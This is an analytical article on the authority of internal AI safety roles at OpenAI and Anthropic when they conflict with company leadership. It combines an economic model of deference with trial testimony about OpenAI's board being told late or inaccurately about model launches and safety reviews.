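# Authority of internal AI safety roles when they conflict with company leadership

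## Internal safety roles at AI companies and the authority they are given

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), employ people to check whether those models are dangerous. Some test models before release. Others do long-term research on keeping AI under control, sit on a committee that reviews releases, or hold a seat on the board. The companies mostly designed these arrangements, wrote the rules and chose the people themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that bases the safeguards a model must have on what the model can do, and promised to appoint an officer to oversee the policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

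A *self-created oversight role* is a safety post, team, committee or board power that a company chose to set up and is free to change. *Outside backing* is support that company leadership cannot withdraw, such as a law, a regulator, a court or a binding agreement with a public authority. A tax inspector has outside backing, unlike a safety researcher whose team exists because the chief executive approved a budget.

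A company's safety rules can rest on both law and voluntary policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond what the law requires and that the company can drop at any time.

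### Six kinds of role

The most powerful overseer is a board with a duty to a mission. In an ordinary company, directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out. OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 did not answer to shareholders and could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a committee that reviewed individual models before release. Microsoft described the board's procedures, which date from 2021, in a paper for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release. Staff documented the risks they had found and how they had addressed them, including any results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. The DSB used these documents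 to review models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not name the board's members in the paper or mention any power to block a release.

Safety research teams have no part in release decisions. They study problems that the company expects to face later, and they need leadership to give them staff and *compute* (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train, test and run AI models). In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced such a team under Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

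A testing team measures what a finished or nearly finished model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team has done this work. Under rules OpenAI introduced at the end of 2023, the team's results go to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appoints for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but that OpenAI says it still exists.

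The head of safety is an ordinary executive post. Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems from 2024 until July 2026. When he left, the chief research officer told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to a vice president for research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). This puts the safety teams in the same line of command as the researchers whose models they check.

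The last role is the officer responsible for a safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this job to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and receives staff reports of breaches. AI Productivity, a trade website, reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, took the post after the policy's first year. A co-founder is hard to push aside, but Kaplan also helps to run the company whose plans he approves.

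| Role | Example | Who appoints | Who can remove | Advice or veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board with a mission duty | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | The sitting directors | Fellow directors | Veto, and power to dismiss the chief executive |
| Pre-release review committee | Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | Review; no veto in Microsoft's description |
| Safety research team | Superalignment team, OpenAI | Company leadership | Company leadership | Neither; it does research |
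| Testing team | Preparedness team, OpenAI | Company leadership | Company leadership | Advice, through the Safety Advisory Group |
| Head of safety | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Company leadership | Company leadership | Advice; leadership decides on release |
| Officer for a safety policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | No rule in the policy | No rule in the policy | Approval, jointly with the chief executive |

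### Advice, veto and real authority

A *veto* is the power to stop a decision, not just advise on it. OpenAI's rules include both vetoes and advisory powers. The Safety Advisory Group's role is advisory. It can recommend that the company release a model, test it further or protect it better, but leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI explained when it revised the rules in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows leadership to reject the group's recommendations.

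The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, can, together with the full board, delay a release until the company has dealt with a safety concern, according to OpenAI's update on its safety and security practices. Under an earlier version of the rules, executives made the decisions and the board could reverse them, as The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported. A right of reversal is weaker than a right of prior consent because the directors have to learn of a decision in time to reverse it. These powers may change again, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version of the framework.

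People inside a company do not always distinguish the power to decide from the power to recommend. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council as holders of "oversight responsibility", though the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

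Anthropic's officer is harder to classify. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. Read literally, the rule lets either of them withhold consent, which would give the officer a veto, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. In one case, when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models already create much the same danger, the risk report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to guard its mission.

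Rules like these determine who has *formal authority*, the recognised right to make a decision. *Real authority* is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. The law firm Foley & Lardner made the same distinction in its commentary on OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, using the terms *de jure* and *de facto*. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove chief executive Sam Altman, but in the firm's view he had the real power, because more than 90% of employees were ready to follow him out of the company and the investors supported him.

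If real authority belongs to whoever wins a dispute, the term explains nothing, because we learn who had it only afterward. The term is useful when it is defined by conditions that can be checked beforehand. These include whether the overseer knows what the company is about to do, whether the overseer can remove the chief executive or only the reverse, and who controls the overseer's staff and compute. They also include how much time the overseer has before a release date, whether leadership can abolish the post, and whether its holder may speak publicly after losing an argument. An overseer with full formal authority may still fall short on any of these.

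### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI is the main example throughout, and its legal structure in 2023 was unusual. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had realised that the research would need very large sums, so they created a *capped-profit* subsidiary, a business that can take private investment but limits what investors may earn from it.

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes OpenAI's corporate structure. The nonprofit, a tax-exempt charity under Delaware law, was at the top. It owned and controlled a small management company, through which it ran the entities below. Employees and outside investors held capped stakes in a partnership, and had signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership and that the nonprofit's charitable purposes would come first. The partnership was the majority owner of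 a further company, and Microsoft was the minority owner. That company's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that investors also lacked shareholders' usual power to vote directors out. Microsoft became a non-voting board observer only after the crisis over Altman's firing. Altman announced the change in the message OpenAI published on his return.

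Six people sat on the board before the crisis. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI researcher Helen Toner and the robotics entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Altman, as chief executive, sat on the board that supervised him, and no member represented the investors.

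On paper, then, OpenAI's investors had almost no say. But Microsoft also supplied computing power. In January 2023, OpenAI (2023) said that it trained all of its models on supercomputers powered by Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that Azure would remain its exclusive cloud provider. Confino called access to those computers Microsoft's bigger trump card. The board could overrule Microsoft on any question, but OpenAI would still depend on Microsoft's computers to keep operating.

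Lawyers disagree about what OpenAI's directors owed and to whom. The company's charter, a statement of its principles, declares a primary fiduciary duty to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on another's behalf. Foley & Lardner doubted that the law lets directors put humanity's interests first to the exclusion of those of investors and employees. Aprill and colleagues argue that the directors owe their duty to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes, and that directors who asked whether the chief executive was serving those purposes were doing their job. Their view seems stronger, given what the investors had signed.

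The board also had limited backing from outside the company. OpenAI designed it, but charity law bound it, and a charity that wants to change its purposes typically has to notify regulators. The law protects the charity's assets and purposes and gives directors a right to decide, but it does not supply them with engineers or chips if the staff walk out. Aprill and colleagues added that regulators would struggle to step in effectively because their budgets were depleted.

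OpenAI changed this structure in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Most Foundation directors also sit on the board of the business. An exception is Zico Kolter, the chair of the SSC, who attends that board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

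### Why only disagreement tests authority

An overseer can appear strong because the company's decisions match their opinions, even if they had no influence on those decisions. Suppose an overseer reviews ten planned releases, approves eight and objects to two, and the company holds back both. If the chief executive had already decided to delay those two because the models were unreliable and would have embarrassed the company, all ten outcomes would have been the same even if the chief executive had never opened the overseer's reports.

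A safety body's decision to approve or reject a launch is weak evidence of its authority if the chief executive agrees with it. The DSB reviewed GPT-4, and the SSC and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a later model. OpenAI released both models. Both reviews may have been thorough, but the releases don't show whether the reviewers could have stopped a launch that leadership wanted. Showing that requires a case in which leadership and the reviewers wanted different outcomes. Ideally, giving way to the reviewers would have harmed the company substantially, and there would be evidence of what leadership wanted before the dispute began.

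Conflicts between safety overseers and chief executives rarely become public, and those that do are probably not typical. A lack of recorded conflict is compatible with either a very strong safety role or a very weak one. A chief executive who expects the overseer to refuse a release may never propose it, so the overseer can have real authority without any visible conflict. Or the overseer may present a worrying test result and the chief executive may willingly change course. This influence may prevent more harm than any veto, but it lasts only while the chief executive is open to persuasion.

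An overseer can lose a dispute with company leadership because the role was weak, because the overseer was wrong on the merits, or because the overseer handled the matter badly. These causes call for different remedies.

Three episodes at OpenAI come closest to a proper test:

- July 2023 to May 2024: OpenAI sets up the Superalignment team and dissolves it ten months later. The team never received the compute it had been promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024).
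- November 2023: the board dismisses Altman on Friday the 17th. He is back within days, and most of the directors who removed him leave.
- May 2024 to April 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-4o and later models amid reports that it had compressed their safety testing. In April 2025 it also revises its rules for release, the subject of Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

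## Why a leader would accept a safety officer's refusal: a simple model

A company that created a safety role can generally overrule whoever holds it. Since the 1990s, economists have studied why a boss who has the right to reverse a subordinate's decision sometimes chooses not to. They explain this choice by what the boss knows and what the boss would lose later by overruling the subordinate.

### How information gives a subordinate authority

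*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects or none. At first neither knows which projects are good, and at least one is so bad that either would rather do nothing than choose blindly. Both can put effort into finding out. With probability E the boss learns what every project is worth, and with probability e the subordinate does. If the boss finds out, she picks her own favourite and ignores the subordinate's advice. If she learns nothing, she does best to approve his proposal, because their interests overlap enough that his favourite is worth something to her too.

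The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that he is informed and she is not. Suppose he is informed nine times in ten (e = 0.9). If she is informed two times in ten (E = 0.2), he has real authority in 72% of cases. If she is informed eight times in ten (E = 0.8), he has it in only 18%, although her right to decide is the same in both cases. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from his. The lower α is, the more reason she has to investigate.

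A chief executive who cannot interpret a test for biological weapons risk may defer to the team that ran it for this reason. But a safety refusal fits the model only partly. The subordinate in the model proposes a project, while a safety officer usually opposes one that a research or product team has proposed. The chief executive also already has a fair idea of what the launch is worth. Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss with little time investigates less and is more likely to approve a subordinate's proposal. At an AI company in a hurry, that probably helps the team that wants to launch.

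In the basic model, a leader who has read and understood the test results and still wants to release the AI model overrules the safety officer. Ignorance also cannot explain why such a leader would accept the officer's refusal.

### Promises that a boss can take back

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the claim that no contract within an organisation can permanently transfer the right to make a decision. Formal authority stays with the boss, who can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The boss can still promise to defer, and will keep that promise if breaking it would do the boss more harm than good. Economists call this a *relational contract*, an informal agreement sustained by what each side expects from the other in future rather than enforced by the courts.

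Aghion and Tirole allow for a subordinate with an irrevocable right to decide, whereas Baker and colleagues assume that the leader can revoke that right. The second assumption seems more realistic for an oversight role that a company creates itself and can rewrite or abolish. OpenAI's 2023 board is a partial exception, because the chief executive could not cancel the directors' legal right to decide.

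Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, model the choice between keeping and breaking a promise. A person earns C in every period if they keep the promise. If they break it, they earn a larger amount, D, once, and then only P, which is less than C, because the other side stops cooperating. Keeping the promise is the better choice if the one-time gain from breaking it, D − C, is smaller than the present value of losing C − P in every later period.

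They also collected evidence that people behave roughly like this. Dal Bó ran a laboratory game in which each player could gain by betraying the other, and found that players cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. Guriev and colleagues studied 161 countries between 1960 and 2006 and found 98 cases of governments nationalising foreign-owned oil assets. Governments did so more often when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The oil case is the closer parallel to a safety role, because a government, like a chief executive, can take back what it granted and is most tempted to when it has a lot to gain.

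### The inequality and a worked example

The same arithmetic can describe a safety refusal. The inequality here is an illustration in the spirit of these papers, and none of them contains it. A leader honours a refusal if

G ≤ δv/(1 − δ) + pL

- G is what the leader gains now by overruling.
- v is what it is worth to the leader, in each period, that people trust the leader to defer.
- δ is the weight the leader puts on the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
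- p is the chance of an outside penalty for overruling.
- L is the size of that penalty.

In Gibbons and Henderson's notation, G is D − C and v is C − P. The fraction is the sum of all the later losses: δv in the next period, δ²v in the one after, and so on. Any unit works if it is used throughout, so the numbers below could be millions of dollars.

| Case | δ | v | p | L | Right side | Gain of 60 | Gain of 120 |
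|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient leader, no penalty | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | Forgone | Taken |
| Impatient leader, no penalty | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Taken | Taken |
| Patient leader, possible penalty | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 140 | Forgone | Forgone |
| Impatient leader, possible penalty | 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 90 | Forgone | Taken |

With δ at 0.9 and no outside penalty, a leader who overrules the safety officer loses 9 in the next period, 8.1 in the one after and 90 in total. The leader therefore accepts the refusal if overruling it would gain 60, but overrules it for a gain of 120. Lowering δ to 0.8 cuts the total loss to 40, so the leader overrules even for a gain of 60. A 50% chance of a penalty of 100 adds 50 to the expected loss. With δ at 0.9, the expected loss is then 140, so the leader accepts the refusal even when overruling it would gain 120.

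A record of accepted refusals is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a leader will accept the next one. A leader who has accepted ten delays that cost 20 each may still overrule when a delay costs 120. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that a boss who deals with many subordinates may build a reputation for "intervening only when justified", giving way on small matters and overruling on important ones. Few decisions matter more to an AI company than the release of its main model, so a safety officer who relies on reputation alone is likely to have the least authority over that decision.

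A leader can also give in to temptation without openly overruling the officer. Gibbons and Henderson describe relationships in which the parties cooperate fully in ordinary periods and only partly when the temptation is high. A leader in such a relationship might accept two weeks of extra testing when the officer had asked for two months.

### What moves each term at an AI company

A rival's launch raises G. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff (Goldman, 2025). According to Sun (2025), who relayed reporting by The Information and The Verge, OpenAI put off work on advertising and AI agents and moved the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, up to December 9 from later in the month. The model came out on December 11. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, denied that the launch was a direct result of the code red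 (Kahn, 2025). None of these reports mentions a safety objection to GPT-5.2, but anyone who had one would have been asking for a delay when OpenAI had more than usual to lose from it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals have this effect. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 participants into two-player races. In each round a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half steps for more money, with a growing risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and, less consistently, when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, so the result needs to be replicated.

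Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the pressure with a model of three competing AI companies. In the main scenario, the contest for commercial leadership makes a company refuse a month's delay unless the delay removes about 11 times as much danger as would otherwise have been enough. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, so the figure shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that speed and is not a measurement.

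Anthropic's leaders have described the same pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outpaced safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had earlier become the policy's responsible officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic kept some commitments that apply whatever its competitors do, including safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons.

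Staff who care about safety raise v. A company that wants to hire such people can offer them a say over releases. According to Aghion and Tirole, a boss might agree to this because giving up a decision that matters a great deal to a subordinate lets the boss pay a lower wage or keep control of something else. Deference also encourages people to speak up. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's withholds information, because a better-informed boss is more able to overrule him. A leader who overrules the safety team may hear less from it the next time.

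This works only if enough employees care more about safety than about the launch or the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff mostly sided with Altman, so the directors had far more reason than he did to fear losing them.

A race can also lower δ. Gibbons and Henderson note that people discount the future more heavily when a relationship may end soon. A chief executive who expects the next two years to settle which company leads has little reason to care whether staff will trust them in year five. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar effect between companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities outrun safety research, and mutual restraint is easier to sustain when the firms put more weight on future profits. Competition may also give a leader more reason to accept a refusal, since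 a rival would gladly hire the researchers who leave.

The product pL represents outside backing, such as the prospect of a fine from a regulator. It is the only part of the right side that does not depend on the leader's patience or the staff's goodwill, but it still has to be large. For example, a 50% chance of losing 100 would not by itself outweigh a gain of 60. People also may not weigh such risks the way the inequality assumes. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose unsafe development.

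### Where the assumptions could fail

In the inequality, a single breach ends trust permanently. Real staff may forgive a breach, particularly if nothing bad follows. If trust came back after three periods, the patient leader in the example would lose about 24 instead of 90, and so would take the gain of 60.

Leaders may also care about safety for its own sake. G should then be the gain minus the harm the leader expects. If a release would earn 120 and the leader puts the expected harm at 40, the remaining gain is 80, and the patient leader gives way without any outside penalty. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which count some of society's losses as their own would find restraint easier. But this helps the officer only if the leader believes the evidence. A leader who cares a great deal about safety can still overrule the officer if they think the world is safer with their own company in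 front. Kaplan also told TIME that Anthropic's leaders felt it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models, which reflects some of this reasoning.

Some leaders probably value control itself. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found in a delegation experiment, reported in *The Lure of Authority*, that people often kept authority when handing it over would have paid them more. G does not include what such a leader loses by deferring.

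A refusal may also be a mistake, and the inequality predicts only whether a leader will accept it. Toyota's factories have long dealt with this problem. A worker who sees a fault can pull a rope, the andon cord, to alert a supervisor, and the production line may stop if the supervisor cannot resolve it. Gibbons and Henderson list ways each side can abuse this arrangement. Workers can pull the cord to avoid work, or never pull it for fear of punishment, and supervisors can punish even justified pulls. Both sides need a shared understanding of which problems are worth a pull and what happens after a mistaken one. This understanding is harder to build at an AI company. A supervisor at Toyota can inspect the fault, but if an AI company never releases a model, nobody finds out for certain whether the release would have done harm. If staff come to think that most refusals are mistaken, they will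 not punish a leader for ignoring them, and v falls.

Staff also can't react to a breach unless they notice it. If there were an even chance that nobody found out, the patient leader's expected loss would fall from 90 to 45, less than the gain of 60. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar effect between companies. Restraint became harder to sustain when firms could temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival responded.

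## What overseers are told: OpenAI's safety reviews and its board before November 2023

Overseers cannot object to a release they don't know about. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had the right to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but most of what they knew about the company came from him and his staff. In Aghion and Tirole's model, they would be a boss who has the right to decide but knows little about the projects. If such a board finds out the facts for itself in 10% of cases and otherwise accepts what it is told, a chief executive who always knows the facts has real authority in the other 90%.

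Former directors and executives have described several occasions when people who needed to know about a launch or a safety review were told late, told inaccurately or not told at all. Some of these accounts first appeared in interviews and a reporter's book, and others came out in court.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business that enriched them. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard the case over three weeks in April and May 2026. On May 18 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

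The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman had misled his directors or executives. Gonzalez Rogers had already told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety of AI", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*.

Witnesses at the trial testified under oath, some in person and others in recorded depositions, which are interviews lawyers conduct before a trial. Lying under oath is a crime, and opposing lawyers can challenge the witness, so this testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper. But the man who brought the case owns a competitor, the AI company xAI, and some of the witnesses had voted to dismiss Altman and lost their board seats when he returned.

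### From submission to approval

On October 27, 2023, three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft published an account of how the DSB worked, which it announced in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023). A model that reached a capability threshold needed a review before its first release and also before its "downstream deployment", which presumably includes building it into a product such as Bing.

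Staff wrote the review documents using Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience with earlier systems, and could include third-party evaluations. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviewed the product that contained the model, and at that stage could add safeguards and measure whether they worked.

Microsoft did not explain how the DSB made decisions. In later accounts, the DSB approved some changes to a model but not others, so it evidently decided on each change separately.

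This procedure depends heavily on the people under review. Someone at one of the two companies has to recognise that a model has reached a threshold and submit it, and the companies' own teams write the documents that the reviewers read. Microsoft's description includes no way to detect a model that nobody submitted. The reviewers also had no settled methods. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* (2026).

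### What directors learned late

According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed insiders for a book about OpenAI, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises an excerpt from the book.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the same test on May 7, 2026. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Campbell did not think this version was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to get into the habit of following its own process before the models became more powerful.

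The DSB did not get to review the model before the India test, and OpenAI's directors did not hear that the DSB had been bypassed. Microsoft ran the DSB jointly with OpenAI, so it skipped a review it had helped design. Microsoft later said that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4, which may still be accurate, because a review could have followed the test.

Hagey also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This seems worse than the silence about India, because directors who are told that the DSB approved everything have less reason to ask about a review than directors who are told nothing. Anyone with the DSB's list of decisions could easily have caught the error.

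ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the directors had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board at the time, testified similarly in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence. But Toner has no such tie to Musk and gave her account two years earlier.

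OpenAI's executives may have had an innocent reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT's launch. The company presented it as a research preview, and they may not have thought directors needed to hear about that kind of launch. Even so, if executives decide which launches to mention, the board can oversee only the ones that executives consider important.

The board also lacked information about matters other than safety. According to Hagey, directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it. Even if he didn't, directors who are supposed to watch for conflicts of interest would want to know who owns such a fund.

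The directors who did not work at OpenAI had few other ways to learn what was happening there. Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, said in his deposition that he had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023. He said he saw McCauley at the company about as often as the board met, and he did not think Toner had attended every meeting in person. Both seemed to him to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, though he found it hard to judge.

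McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that she and her colleagues came to doubt what Altman, the chief executive, told them, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported on May 8. Toner had described the same loss of trust in a 2024 interview. She said the board took so long to act because Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, according to Fortune (2024).

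Her remark points to a difficulty in this kind of oversight. Any single incident could be a slip, because a chief executive deals with hundreds of matters and will sometimes misremember what a committee decided. Directors can tell a series of slips from a habit only if they keep a record over months and check it against evidence other than the chief executive's explanations.

### The legal department and GPT-4 Turbo

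Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. In a recorded deposition played in court on May 6, 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's.

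The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. McCauley named it when she described the same false statement in her deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about "the Turbo matter" while questioning him about the DSB.

People could reasonably have disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, since the DSB had already reviewed GPT-4 and the new version might not have reached any further threshold. Altman would have been passing on ordinary advice if the company's lawyers had said it didn't need one, but Murati complained that they had never said this.

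Witnesses and lawyers disagreed on whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's side as an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. Schizer had no knowledge of what OpenAI had done. The judge later reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

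Murati testified that she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway, according to the website AI Directory. Sutskever, asked the same question in his deposition, said he did not know.

Murati's answer is the most likely to be right. Of these people, only she claimed to have dealt with the matter herself, and she had just accused Altman of telling her something false, so she had little reason to protect him by saying the review took place. She did have a reason to protect herself, since a chief technology officer who let a model be released without a required review would share the blame. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, also judged that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story. A dated decision from the DSB would settle the question. Without one, the DSB probably reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, but this is not certain. No witness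 who was in a position to know supports Molo's claim that it did not.

If Murati is right, the review happened because she asked Kwon. The DSB's own procedure gave it no way to learn of a model that the chief technology officer believed to be exempt. Murati could check because she worked in the building, knew which lawyer to ask and was senior enough to get an answer. A director who visited for board meetings would have found it much harder to check.

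### Sutskever's memo

In sworn testimony on October 1, 2025, Sutskever confirmed that before Altman's dismissal he had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the three directors who did not work for OpenAI. He had already told them of his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

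Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, did not send the memo to Altman, who was also on the board. He explained that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo as a self-deleting email because he worried that it would leak. So he believed that directors could gather information about the chief executive only in secret.

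The secrecy made the memo less reliable. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check what she told him with the other people involved. In one section, he wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB, but he never spoke to Kwon. He also included a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, which Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not verified a similar claim about Brockman, he said that it had not occurred to him.

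In 2023 he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review of GPT-4 Turbo. By 2025 he realised he had not known. He said he had learned no new facts that changed his view of the matter, but he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is. He said secondhand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

This would have been good advice for the directors in 2023. They had stopped trusting what Altman told them and turned to a memo based largely on what Murati told Sutskever. Murati later confirmed the central point about the DSB under oath, so their trust in her on that point looks justified. But the accounts of the conversation about the legal department are not independent. Sutskever's came from Murati, and McCauley, who received his memo, may have had hers from the same source. Only Murati, Altman and Kwon had firsthand knowledge of it.

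The directors could quickly have asked Kwon what the legal department had decided and checked the DSB's records to see whether the DSB had reviewed the model. But Kwon worked for Altman and might have told him that directors were asking. A board that gets all its information from the chief executive's subordinates has to choose between checking its facts and keeping its inquiry quiet. If it had staff or investigators who reported only to the board, it could check facts with less risk of revealing the inquiry.

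### Altman's answers

Altman testified on May 12, 2026. Molo asked whether he agreed with Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he did not. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (Wang, 2026). He also criticised how the board had handled his removal.

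When Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie. The board had announced in 2023 that he was not "consistently candid", and Altman doubted that this was the full reason for its decision, Daily Journal reported. When Molo asked about people who had called him deceptive, Altman said, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

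None of these general denials explains how the board came to believe that the DSB had approved three features, or why Altman and Kwon gave Murati different accounts of the legal department's view.

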